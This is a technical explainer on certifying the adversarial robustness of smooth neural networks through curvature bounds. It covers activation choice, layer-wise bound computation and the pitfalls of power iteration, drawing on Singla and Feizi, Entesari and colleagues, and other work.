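Sometimes the radius ρ is fixed in advance and the question is how low the margin can fall within it. Singla and Feizi call this the attack problem and treat it the same way. They minimise

F(z) + ½η(‖z − x‖² − ρ²)

over all z. For positive η the added term is zero or negative inside the ball, so this minimum is a lower bound on the margin there. The Hessian is now ∇²F + ηI, and the expression is convex for every η ≥ −m. If the minimising point for the best η lies exactly on the surface of the ball, the added term is zero and no point in the ball has a lower margin. If the lower bound is positive, it certifies the prediction at radius ρ whether or not the point passes this test.

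For ρ = 0.5 in the example, the worst point is (0.5, 0), with a margin of 0.5. With m = −0.5, the method finds this point and proves it is the worst. With m = −4, the minimising point is only at distance 0.25, so the test fails, but the dual still proves that the margin is at least 0.375. The quadratic bound used for the closed form would guarantee only that the margin is at least 0.

This provably worst point can also replace the output of an ordinary attack in adversarial training.

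### How often the test succeeds

Singla and Feizi applied both tests to fully connected networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on MNIST with and without a penalty on the curvature bound. They always used the class the network ranked second as the rival, and they set the ball's radius to 0.5.

| Layers | Penalty weight | Accuracy | Worst point in ball found | Nearest boundary point found |
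|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 98.77% | 5.05% | 2.24% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 98.30% | 100% | 44.17% |
| 3 | 0 | 98.52% | 0% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 97.60% | 100% | 22.59% |
| 4 | 0 | 98.22% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 95.24% | 100% | 19.53% |

Without a penalty, the test fails mainly because the curvature bounds are so large. In networks trained without it, the average bound was about 72 for two layers, 3,300 for three and 344,000 for four, while the largest curvatures measured at test images averaged only 7, 19 and 87. With the average four-layer bound, the test would succeed for a boundary just 0.1 away only if the slope there were above 34,000. The penalty brought the average bound below 3 at all three depths.

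It is easier to prove that a point is the worst in the ball than that it is the nearest boundary point. The two conditions have the same form, but the one for the worst point has ρ in place of D. In penalised networks of this kind, the average certified radius was above 1, so most boundary points were well outside the ball of radius ρ = 0.5, and the required slope of |m|/2 was much smaller than |m| · D.

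The four-layer rows may mix two activation functions. Singla and Feizi label the network as sigmoid, but the accuracies they give for its penalised versions are identical to those of a tanh network elsewhere in the paper. The two- and three-layer networks don't have this problem, and they show the same pattern.

These percentages measure the precision of the proof, and a higher percentage does not mean a more robust network. When the penalty weight on the two-layer network rose from 0.01 to 0.03, the share of nearest points found increased from 15.68% to 44.17%, but certified accuracy at radius 0.5 fell slightly, from 95.59% to 94.94%.

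The test covers only one rival class at a time. To show that a point is the nearest adversarial example of any class, the certifier must pass the test for one rival and prove a radius at least as large for each of the others. It makes sense to start with the class with the second-highest score. On a penalised two-layer network, the average certificate was 1.55 against that class, 2.00 against a random one and 2.41 against the lowest-scoring one.

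### When the search is worth its cost

The closed form needs one gradient per rival, while the search needs up to 600. On a CPU, Singla and Feizi's implementation of the search took about 0.2 seconds to check one image against one rival for a two-layer network, 0.5 seconds for three layers and 0.7 to 0.9 seconds for four. This is fast enough for a test set but slow for a training loop. Entesari and colleagues note that the closed-form radius is differentiable, so training can directly encourage large radii. The closed form also works for any lp norm, while the search relies on the constant upward curvature of the squared l2 distance.

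If K bounds curvature of both signs, as it does for Singla and Feizi's deeper networks, the search can certify at most about 2.41 times the closed-form radius. Setting z = x in the dual shows that d(η) ≤ ηF(x) ≤ F(x)/K, so the search cannot certify more than √(2F/K). When 2KF is at least G², this bound is at most about 2.41 times the closed-form radius. When 2KF is smaller than G², an attack certificate exists, and it shows that the distance to the boundary itself is at most about 2.41 times the closed-form radius.

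The search gains little over the closed form when KF/G² is very small or very large. If the ratio is well below 1, the closed form is already close to the true distance. If it is 100, the search can add at most 7%, because the curvature bound limits both methods, and tightening that bound would help more. Entesari and colleagues combined the two improvements by running Singla and Feizi's search with their own tighter curvature bound on a six-layer MNIST network, and obtained larger radii than with the original bound.

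It makes sense to compute the closed form for every image and search only when an image has neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example. In the six-layer CIFAR-10 network of Entesari and colleagues, just 130 of the 10,000 test images had neither at radius 36/255 after an attack with projected gradient descent. The search is also the right choice for finding the nearest adversarial example itself, for instance to measure how far an ordinary attack overshoots it.

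### The contrast with ReLU networks

A ReLU network has no finite K, but it is piecewise linear, so a certifier can write the distance problem for l1 or l-infinity perturbations as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Entesari and colleagues note that solvers can find the global optimum of such programs but scale poorly. Smooth networks lack this piecewise structure, and Entesari and colleagues describe computing their exact distances as effectively intractable.

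Singla and Feizi cite a proof that verifying the robustness of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every such network unless P = NP. (They state this result for l2 balls, but their own table of methods lists the cited work under the l-infinity norm.) For smooth networks, they say, one can find the worst perturbation as well as verify robustness.

This comparison needs qualifying because the hardness result covers all ReLU networks and all inputs, while the curvature method gives exact answers only where its test passes. Smoothness alone does not make the problem tractable. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth function that bends very sharply hardly changes the network's outputs, but it makes K very large and shrinks the permitted range of η to almost nothing. The problem becomes tractable when the proven curvature bound is small compared with the slope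 at the boundary, and a network usually has to be trained to meet this condition.

For two-layer ReLU networks, Singla and Feizi instead replace F with a quadratic function that is provably below it within a ball, then compute the distance at which this function reaches zero. This gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because the quadratic function can reach zero before F does. The calculation belongs to a small family of non-convex problems that can be solved exactly and efficiently. On MNIST, the method took 2.3 seconds per image and gave an average radius of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for CROWN, a certification method that bounds each neuron by simpler functions.

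## How to choose an activation function

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation z, and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function to it. The network's curvature depends partly on how sharply this function bends.

### Why a ReLU network has no finite K

ReLU returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. As a result, the gradient of a ReLU network jumps where two of its linear pieces meet. Two inputs on either side of that boundary can be arbitrarily close while their gradients differ by a fixed amount, so no finite K satisfies the definition. The input Hessian is zero inside each linear piece, so someone who measured it at test images might wrongly conclude that K = 0.

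Setting the curvature bound K to zero because ReLU's second derivative is zero wherever it exists can give a radius that is far too large. For example, at x = 0 the margin F(x) = 1 − 0.1x − 10·ReLU(x − 1) has value F = 1, gradient magnitude G = 0.1 and second derivative zero. With K = 0, the radius is F/G = 10, but the margin reaches zero at about x = 1.09.

Softplus, (1/α)·ln(1 + e^(αz)), is a smooth approximation of ReLU. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, and the sharpness α controls how quickly. At z = 0, the gap between softplus and ReLU reaches its maximum of (ln 2)/α, and the second derivative of softplus reaches its maximum of α/4. Raising α from 10 to 1,000 shrinks the maximum gap from 0.069 to 0.0007 but raises the maximum second derivative from 2.5 to 250. The curvature bound therefore grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU. Other smooth replacements have the same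 problem, because if a function's slope rises by 1 over an interval of width w, its second derivative must be at least 1/w somewhere in that interval.

Singla and Feizi avoid K for two-layer ReLU networks by building their quadratic lower bound neuron by neuron. Inside the ball, each pre-activation stays within a known interval, where one quadratic bounds the ReLU from below and another bounds it from above. They use the lower quadratic for neurons that raise the margin and the upper one for neurons that reduce it. Adding these up gives the bound on F. With a third layer, the same substitution would produce a polynomial of degree four, which the efficient method for quadratics can't handle.

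### The smooth alternatives

| Activation | Formula | Largest slope | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.25 | 0.096 |
| Tanh | tanh(z) | 1 | 0.770 |
| Softplus, sharpness α | (1/α)·ln(1 + e^(αz)) | 1 | α/4 |
| Swish, sharpness α | z·sigmoid(αz) | 1.10 | α/2 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z), with Φ the normal distribution function | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| Mish | z·tanh(ln(1 + e^z)) | 1.09 | 0.64 |
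| ELU | z if z ≥ 0, otherwise e^z − 1 | 1 | 1 (undefined at z = 0) |
| ReLU | max(z, 0) | 1 | no finite bound |

Swish with α = 1 is also called SiLU. Centred softplus is softplus shifted to pass through the origin, and it has the same two constants.

The method of Entesari and colleagues covers the version of the ELU in the table because its slope is continuous and changes at a rate of at most 1. The general ELU multiplies e^z − 1 by a parameter, and its slope jumps at zero unless that parameter is 1. The SELU, a scaled variant with a parameter of about 1.67, has this jump, so it has no finite K.

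For fixed weights, the bound on a whole network's curvature is proportional to the largest second derivative of its activation. The bound also multiplies the activation's largest slope from layer to layer, so Swish's largest slope of 1.10 becomes a factor of 2.6 over ten layers.

Softplus has an advantage in two-layer networks because its second derivative is never negative. A softplus neuron that raises the margin can add only upward curvature, which does no harm, so only the neurons that reduce the margin contribute to Singla and Feizi's lower eigenvalue bound m. With sigmoid and tanh, all neurons contribute because the second derivative can be positive or negative.

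### Why a small constant does not guarantee a small K

One can turn a two-layer tanh network into a sigmoid network that computes the same function, and so has the same curvature, even though the table lists tanh as eight times as curved as the sigmoid. Since tanh(z) = 2·sigmoid(2z) − 1, this takes doubling the weights into and out of each hidden neuron and adjusting the biases. The larger weights exactly offset the sigmoid's smaller curvature.

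In practice the activation can still affect where training ends up. For Singla and Feizi's four-layer MNIST networks without a curvature penalty, the average curvature bound was about a hundred times larger with tanh than with sigmoid (37 million against 344,000). With a small penalty, the bounds were 12.2 and 10.2. The certified accuracies at l2 radius 0.5, with the same penalty weight, were also close:

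| Layers | Sigmoid | Tanh | Softplus (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.59% | 95.00% | 95.50% |
| 3 | 94.99% | 94.16% | 94.44% |
| 4 | 93.41% | 91.37% | 93.35% |

The penalty matters far more than the choice among these three functions, although tanh falls about two points behind at four layers.

### Smooth activations in adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't require a finite K, but a smooth activation can still help. In *Smooth Adversarial Training*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against a one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 brightness levels, then tested it with 200 steps of projected gradient descent. Robust accuracy was 33.0% with ReLU, 38.7% with softplus at α = 10, and 42.3% with SiLU. Accuracy on unperturbed images hardly changed.

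"Smooth Adversarial Training" attributes the robustness gained from smooth activations to better gradients during training. To test this, the paper keeps ReLU in the forward pass and uses the slope of softplus only when computing gradients, both for the attack and for the weight updates. This raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 36.9%. The trained network was still a ReLU network, which has no finite curvature bound K, so a smaller K cannot explain the improvement.

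Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) studied a different effect, robust overfitting, in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. Partway through adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Singla and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs against a ten-step attack of l-infinity size 8/255, changing only the activation, and tested it with a 20-step attack and five restarts. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its last column is for the checkpoint that did best on separate validation images. LiSHT is the function z·tanh(z).

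| Activation | Largest second derivative | Training, final | Test, final | Gap | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 45.06 | 50.31% |
| ReLU | no finite bound | 82.46% | 49.25% | 33.21 | 51.06% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 16.14 | 50.15% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 57.00% | 49.18% | 7.82 | 49.62% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 7.24 | 49.41% |

Low-curvature activations reduced overfitting, but mostly by lowering training accuracy. Switching from ReLU to SiLU lowered training accuracy by 26 points and final test accuracy by 0.3 points. The benefit was clearer on CIFAR-100, where final test accuracy was 24.29% with SiLU and 18.81% with ReLU. Stopping at the best checkpoint removed this difference too (25.82% with SiLU and 25.91% with ReLU). So low-curvature activations seem to be mainly a substitute for early stopping, useful when training to the end.

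Singla and colleagues also varied the sharpness of Swish. Raising α from 0.5 to 10 increased the gap from 1.76 to 38.57 points, but final test accuracy also rose, from 45.24% to 50.63%, so the network that overfitted least was the least robust. This fits poorly with their theoretical motivation, an argument from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that assumes a fixed margin and gradient. They did measure larger input-Hessian eigenvalues in networks with more curved activations, but changing the activation also changes the margin and gradient.

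The activation function did not have to be smooth to reduce overfitting. Leaky ReLU has slope k for negative z, so its kink becomes milder as k approaches 1. With k = 0.5, the gap was 4.03 points, compared with 32.99 for ordinary ReLU (k = 0), although neither network has a finite K.

### Is there a best amount of curvature?

*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) looks directly for the best maximum second derivative. It uses a family of three activations: softplus, Swish (the derivative of softplus multiplied by the input z), and a third function made by applying the same operation to Swish. Their largest second derivatives are α/4, α/2 and α, so adjusting the parameter α can give functions of different shapes the same peak curvature. The experiments varied this peak from 1 to 50 under three adversarial training methods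 (DAJAT, DKL and TRADES), with attacks of l-infinity size 8/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for both a ResNet-18 and a wider network.

For the ResNet-18 trained with DAJAT on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELU | 1 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
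| Swish, α = 1 | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| Mish | 0.64 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| ReLU | no finite bound | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| GELU | 0.80 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Third function, α = 7 | 7 | 86.08% | 54.49% |
| Softplus, α = 28 | 7 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
| Swish, α = 14 | 7 | 87.24% | 54.79% |

(The paper lists 0.362 for Mish, but its second derivative at zero is 0.64.)

The pattern is probably real for these networks. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, so the 0.3-point differences between the three functions at the bottom mean little, and picking the best of many single runs somewhat overstates the winner's score. But each curve consists of many separate runs, and a lead of about three points over ReLU and GELU is hard to attribute to chance. Singla and colleagues' Swish results also support the pattern, with the highest test accuracy at α = 10, where the largest second derivative is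 5.

There is less evidence for the upper end of the range. According to the description of the main experiment's results, α itself ranged from 1 to 50. If so, the peak second derivative reached at most 12.5 for softplus and 25 for Swish, and only the third function covered the whole range.

Peak curvature also does not explain the differences between the standard activations. Of the four smooth ones, ELU has the largest second derivative and by far the lowest robust accuracy. The order was different again on ImageNet, where SiLU, with a peak of 0.5, beat softplus, with a peak of 2.5, by 3.6 points, and both beat ReLU. The disagreement may be due to the weaker training attack and smaller perturbation that Xie and colleagues used, but the range of 4 to 10 is not universal.

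The proposed explanation concerns a different Hessian, which describes how the loss curves as the *weights* change. Yu and colleagues derive how the activation's second derivative enters the diagonal of this matrix, and find that the diagonal is smallest overall when the peak is between 4 and 10. They measured this in networks with ordinary training, so it is indirect evidence about adversarially trained ones. Also, a loss that is flat in the weights can still be sharply curved in the inputs.

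The range also depends on the scale of the pre-activations. In all three functions, sharpness α has the same effect as multiplying the pre-activation by α and dividing the output by α, and the neighbouring weights can do both. If every pre-activation were ten times larger, the equivalent range would be 0.4 to 1. Residual networks such as the two tested usually contain layers that keep pre-activations at a typical size of about 1, which may be why the range was so stable. There is little reason to expect the same range in a plain fully connected network.

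### Sharp activations and useful certificates

A peak between 4 and 10 corresponds to softplus with α between 16 and 40, or Swish with α between 8 and 20. These functions are close to ReLU. With α = 28, most of softplus's bend lies within 0.06 of zero, where about 5% of pre-activations would fall if they followed a standard normal distribution.

Singla and Feizi's useful certificates come from much gentler functions, whose second derivatives peak at 0.096, 0.25 and 0.77. For the same weights, softplus with α = 28 has a curvature bound 28 times that of softplus with α = 1, which makes the certified radius about five times smaller where curvature dominates it. Training with a curvature penalty could shrink the weights to compensate. But the activation would then bend only gently over the range of its pre-activations, and the network might lose any advantage the sharp activation gave it under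 attack.

Yu and colleagues measured accuracy under l-infinity attacks and computed no certificates, while Singla and Feizi certified l2 radii. For certification, sigmoid or softplus at α = 1 with a curvature penalty is a good starting point. For adversarial training without a certificate, Swish with α around 10 is a reasonable first choice on CIFAR-sized images, and SiLU on ImageNet. Neither slows training much. In a timing test by Yu and colleagues, SiLU trained as fast as ReLU but used about a third more memory.

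## How to compute a curvature bound for a whole network

A certificate needs a curvature bound K that holds at every input, and there are too many inputs to check individually. The available methods use the chain rule to split the network's curvature into contributions from individual layers, then replace whatever depends on the input with the largest value it can take. The resulting bound depends only on the weights and on c₁ and c₂, the largest absolute values of the activation function σ's first and second derivatives. For tanh, c₁ is 1 and c₂ is about 0.77.

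### The Hessian as a sum over layers

A neuron outputs a = σ(z), where the pre-activation z depends on the input x. Differentiating twice gives

∇²a = σ″(z) ∇z ∇zᵀ + σ′(z) ∇²z.

So a neuron creates new curvature where σ bends, and it passes on the curvature of earlier layers multiplied by its slope. Singla and Feizi applied this step repeatedly, from the last layer back to the first, and obtained the exact input Hessian of the margin for a network with n layers:

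∇²F(x) = Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ diag(sᵢ σ″(zᵢ)) Jᵢ, with i running from 1 to n − 1.

Each hidden layer contributes one term, built from three factors:

- Jᵢ is the Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives) of the layer's pre-activations with respect to the input. It describes how a small change in x reaches layer i, and it appears twice because a second derivative involves two changes.
- σ″(zᵢ) lists how sharply the activation bends at each neuron's current pre-activation.
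- sᵢ lists the derivative of the margin with respect to each neuron's output, which is how much that neuron matters to F.

Each diagonal entry of the middle matrix is the product of sᵢ and σ″(zᵢ) for one neuron. With a single neuron per layer, F = w₃σ(w₂σ(w₁x)), the first layer contributes w₁² · σ″(z₁) · w₃σ′(z₂)w₂ and the second contributes (w₂σ′(z₁)w₁)² · σ″(z₂) · w₃.

### Two-layer networks

With one hidden layer, J₁ is the first weight matrix and s₁ is a fixed vector u. Its entry uⱼ is neuron j's weight to the correct class minus its weight to the rival class. If wⱼ is the vector of weights into neuron j, the Hessian is the sum over neurons of uⱼ σ″(zⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ, where only σ″(zⱼ) changes with the input.

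Singla and Feizi therefore replace each σ″(zⱼ) with the smallest or largest value σ″ can take. To build a lower matrix N, they use the smallest value where uⱼ is positive and the largest where uⱼ is negative. They make the opposite choices to build an upper matrix P. For every input x and direction v, vᵀHv then lies between vᵀNv and vᵀPv, so the smallest eigenvalue of N is a valid m and the largest eigenvalue of P is a valid M.

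This method keeps each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together, which can make the bound much tighter. Suppose one tanh neuron has incoming weights (2, 0) and uⱼ = 0.1, and another has incoming weights (0, 1) and uⱼ = 1. The method gives a bound of c₂. A cruder bound would multiply c₂ by the largest uⱼ and the squared norm of the weight matrix. This gives 4c₂, because it pairs the large incoming weight of one neuron with the large outgoing weight of the other.

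The matrices are still computed as if every neuron reached its worst curvature at the same input. A tanh neuron reaches its worst curvature only when its pre-activation is about +0.66 or −0.66, depending on the sign of uⱼ. In an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden neurons, there is generally no single input that brings every neuron to that value.

### The 2020 bound for deeper networks

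With more layers, Jᵢ and sᵢ also depend on the input, because they contain the slopes of other layers. Singla and Feizi bound the two separately and add up the layers:

‖∇²F(x)‖ ≤ c₂ Σᵢ rᵢ² tᵢ.

Here rᵢ is an upper bound on the norm of Jᵢ. It starts at r₁ = ‖W₁‖, and each further layer multiplies it by c₁‖Wᵢ‖. The other factor, tᵢ, is an upper bound on the largest entry of sᵢ. Its computation starts from the absolute values of u and works backwards through the network, multiplying at each layer by c₁ and by the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The bound tᵢ is the largest entry of the resulting vector at layer i.

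Both steps lose information. The product of norms assumes that the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Taking absolute values removes all cancellation between positive and negative weights. The sum also combines worst cases that cannot occur together. A tanh neuron reaches its maximum slope of 1 only at zero, where its second derivative is zero, yet the bound uses the maximum slope in one term and the maximum second derivative in another.

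### The composition rule

Entesari and colleagues avoid the Hessian altogether. They treat the network as a chain of functions and ask how fast the Jacobian of a chain can change. Let h(x) = f(g(x)), write Df for the Jacobian of f, and let L and K denote Lipschitz and curvature constants. Then

Dh(x) − Dh(y) = Df(g(x)) [Dg(x) − Dg(y)] + [Df(g(x)) − Df(g(y))] Dg(y).

The first product is at most L_f K_g ‖x − y‖ in size. In the second, g can move its two outputs apart by L_g‖x − y‖, so the Jacobian of f changes by at most K_f L_g‖x − y‖, and multiplying by Dg(y) brings in L_g again. For the l2 norm, this proves

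K_h ≤ L_f K_g + K_f L_g².

In other lp norms, the square becomes the product of g's Lipschitz constants in that norm and in its dual.

To apply the rule to a network, one needs a curvature constant for a single layer σ(Wx). Its Jacobian is diag(σ′(Wx))W. When the input moves by a distance d, the pre-activation of neuron j moves by at most d times the norm of row j of W, and its slope changes by at most c₂ times that. The layer's curvature constant is therefore at most

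c₂ × ‖W‖ × (largest row norm of W).

The algorithm works forward through the network, tracking a curvature bound K and a Lipschitz bound L for the layers so far. It starts with K = 0 and L = 1. At each layer, the new K is the layer's curvature constant times L², plus the layer's Lipschitz constant times the old K. The algorithm then multiplies L by the layer's Lipschitz constant. The linear output layer, with weight vector u, adds no curvature and multiplies K by at most ‖u‖.

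For example, a network might have three tanh layers whose weight matrices each have norm 2 and largest row norm 1. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and a curvature constant of 0.77 × 2 × 1 = 1.54. After one layer, the curvature bound K is 1.54 and the Lipschitz constant L is 2. After two, K is 1.54 × 2² + 2 × 1.54 = 9.24 and L is 4. After three, K is 1.54 × 4² + 2 × 9.24, or about 43.1.

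Halving every weight reduces the norms to 1 and the largest row norms to 0.5. Each layer's curvature constant falls to 0.385 and L stays at 1 throughout, so K is the sum 3 × 0.385, or about 1.15, which is 37 times smaller than before. The certified radius does not grow in proportion, because the margins shrink too. Entesari and colleagues use the same simplification for networks whose layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, where K grows only in proportion to depth.

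They also tighten the single-layer constant for the l2 norm by multiplying each row of W by its own norm and taking the norm of the resulting matrix, instead of multiplying ‖W‖ by the largest row norm. If W has one row (3, 0) and sixteen rows (0, 1), the simple formula gives 12c₂ and the refined one gives 9c₂, the exact value for this layer.

### Tightening the Lipschitz terms

Because the recursion squares L, overestimating L can make the curvature bound much looser. Multiplying the layers' norms to bound L ignores that common activation functions never decrease. For example, it allows for slopes between −1 and 1, although the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1. We can use this narrower range by writing tanh(z) = ½z + ψ(z), where the remainder ψ has a slope between −½ and ½ and therefore a Lipschitz constant of only ½. Control theorists call this rewriting a loop transformation. It is the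 basis of LipLT, a method for bounding Lipschitz constants that Fazlyab and coauthors introduced in a 2023 paper.

For a single plain layer the transformation changes nothing, because ½‖W‖ + ½‖W‖ is just ‖W‖. It helps once the linear parts of successive layers combine. Expanding two tanh layers in this way gives

L ≤ ¼‖W₂W₁‖ + ¾‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

‖W₂W₁‖ is smaller than ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ unless W₁ maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction that W₂ stretches most. In the example with norms of 2, suppose ‖W₂W₁‖ is 2 instead of the maximum of 4. L after two layers then falls from 4 to 3.5, and K after three layers falls from 43.1 to 37.3. L can fall by at most a quarter over two such layers and three eighths over three. LipLT needs the norm of the product of the weight matrices in every run of consecutive layers, and Entesari and colleagues identify this as one of the parts of their algorithm that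 takes the most computation.

### Residual and convolutional layers

A residual layer, Ax + Bσ(Wx), adds a linear path around the activation. The linear path adds no curvature, so the layer's curvature constant is the earlier one for σ(Wx) times ‖B‖. The linear path does affect the Lipschitz constant, and the loop transformation can tighten the bound on that constant even within one layer. For example, x − tanh(x) has a slope between 0 and 1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Adding the Lipschitz constants of x and tanh(x) gives a bound of 2, while the loop transformation gives the exact value, |1 − ½| + ½ = 1.

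A convolutional layer slides small filters over an image, which is equivalent to multiplying by a very large matrix. A typical first layer, with 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels on a 224 × 224 colour image, corresponds to a matrix with about 120 billion entries, most of them zero. The composition rule can be applied without writing out this matrix. Power iteration can estimate the matrix's norm using only convolutions, and its largest row norm equals the largest filter norm, since each row contains the weights of one filter.

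Entesari and colleagues argue that the 2020 bound would take too much computation for such layers, which is true if one writes the matrices out. For a single margin, one could instead run the backward pass with absolute values as a convolution, using the absolute values of the filter weights.

### How the bounds grow with depth

To compare the two bounds, suppose every layer has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 tanh neurons, and every weight is +1/32 or −1/32 at random. Each row then has norm 1 and each matrix has norm close to 2, as in the worked example. Let the entries of u also be ±1/32, so ‖u‖ = 1. The table gives the resulting bounds on K, computed with plain products of norms, without LipLT.

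| Hidden layers | 2020 bound | Composition rule | Composition rule, hidden weights halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.54 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 9.2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 112 | 43 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 3,600 | 185 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 115,000 | 764 | 1.92 |

The 2020 bound is smaller for one or two hidden layers, because it uses the largest entry of u where the composition rule uses the norm of the whole vector. But each backward pass through a layer multiplies the 2020 bound's tᵢ by 32, the sum of 1,024 absolute weights, while the composition rule multiplies by the layer's norm, which is 2. The newer composition rule therefore gives the smaller bound from three hidden layers on. With one hidden layer, the matrices P and N never give a larger bound than the composition rule, whatever the weights. Both bounds are valid, so a certifier can compute both and keep the smaller one.

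Trained networks show a similar pattern. The next table shows the ratio of Singla and Feizi's proven bound to the largest curvature they measured at test images, for MNIST networks each trained on its own worst-case perturbations.

| Layers | Sigmoid, no penalty | Tanh, no penalty | Sigmoid, penalty weight 0.01 | Tanh, penalty weight 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 171 | 133 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
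| 4 | 3,949 | 40,657 | 6.1 | 6.4 |

Without a penalty, deeper networks were more curved. The measured curvature of the tanh networks rose from 13 to 134 to 914, but the bound rose much faster. If the four-layer sigmoid bound is 3,949 times too large, a certified radius that depends mainly on curvature will be about 63 times too small.

These ratios are upper limits on how loose the bound is, because the curvature could be higher somewhere between the test images. They also vary between networks. In the caption to one of their plots, Singla and Feizi give a ratio of 15,418 for a four-layer sigmoid network without a penalty, about four times the figure in their table, and do not explain the difference. Penalising K during training makes the gap much smaller at every depth, but it still grows with the number of layers.

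With a six-layer network on MNIST, Entesari and colleagues obtained larger certified radii using the composition rule than using the 2020 bound. They plot the improvement but do not give an average. The test may favour their method, because they trained the network with a curvature penalty and do not say which bound it used. Penalizing one bound during training would shrink that bound more than the other.

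### Power iteration and false certificates

All these formulas use operator norms of matrices, and the usual way to compute them is power iteration. To estimate the norm of a matrix W, it starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with WᵀWv, and computes ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most. The norm is the largest value this ratio can take, so the estimate never exceeds it. Stopping early therefore underestimates K and overstates the certified radius.

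In the random-weight example, where the true norm is about 2, one step of power iteration gives about 1.58. The three-layer K is then 15.5 instead of 43.1, and a radius that depends mainly on curvature is about 1.7 times too large. Twenty-five steps, the number Singla and Feizi used, give 1.97 and a K of 40.4. Since K is usually well above the true curvature, a certificate based on a slightly low K will often still be true, but it is no longer proven.

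A rough estimate of the norm does little harm during training. Singla and Feizi run one step per weight update there, starting from the previous update's vector. Entesari and colleagues also assume one step per norm when they analyze how much computation is needed. Adding a few steps isn't enough for the final certificates, because the estimate can still be too low after any finite number of steps.

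Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that power iteration can greatly underestimate a layer's norm in an earlier Lipschitz certifier by Leino and coauthors. To avoid dividing by zero, the certifier's code adds a billionth to the length of the vector before rescaling it. When a layer's weights are tiny, this shrinks the vector at every step, which lowers the estimated norm.

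To exploit the error, they trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. This leaves the network's true Lipschitz constants essentially unchanged. The certifier certified 98.42% of the test images as correctly classified and robust at an l2 radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of those images. In other tests, the certifier accepted outputs in which all classes had the same score, and it computed Lipschitz constants of zero because of rounding errors.

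Their own certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches the operator norm from above. It replaces a matrix M with MᵀM n times, then takes the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The 2ⁿ-th root of this number is an upper bound on the operator norm of the original matrix, because the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the operator norm. The two methods give roughly the following estimates for one of the random matrices above.

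| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 32.0 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 6.73 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 3.31 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.87 | 2.04 |

Stopping Gram iteration early makes the certificate looser, but it remains valid. Each step takes more computation than a step of power iteration because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector.

Tobler and colleagues wrote the certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that the code returns valid bounds. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra without proof. The program calculates with exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers. To keep the fractions manageable, it truncates matrix entries to 16 decimal places and adds an upper bound on the resulting error.

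The verified program's certified accuracy was almost as high as the unverified program's. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the verified program certified 95.74% of predictions at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified one. On a CIFAR-10 network, its certified accuracy at radius 0.141 was 35.95%, 0.22 points lower than the unverified program's. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, but this only has to be done once per network.

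The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and its proof assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers. It does not bound curvature, but the same approach would work for K, because every term in the composition rule increases with every norm it contains, so upper bounds on the norms give an upper bound on K. A sound curvature certificate would also have to round c₁, c₂ and G up and F down.

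### Guaranteed norms for convolutions

A common shortcut for convolutional layers introduces a further error. It reshapes the filter weights into a matrix with one row per filter and uses the norm of that matrix as the norm of the layer. In *Fantastic Four*, Singla and Feizi (2019) proved that multiplying the matrix norm by √(hw), where h and w are the height and width of the filters, gives a valid upper bound on the layer's norm. For 3 × 3 filters, the factor is 3. They derived similar bounds from three other reshapings, and the smallest of the four is the best to use.

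In their results for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the shortcut without the factor underestimates the norm of all 17 convolutional layers listed, by factors of about 1.6 to 3.9. The guaranteed bound is 1.8 times the exact norm for the first layer and between 1.02 and 1.55 times for the others. It took about 0.03 seconds per layer, while one of the exact methods took up to 16 seconds.

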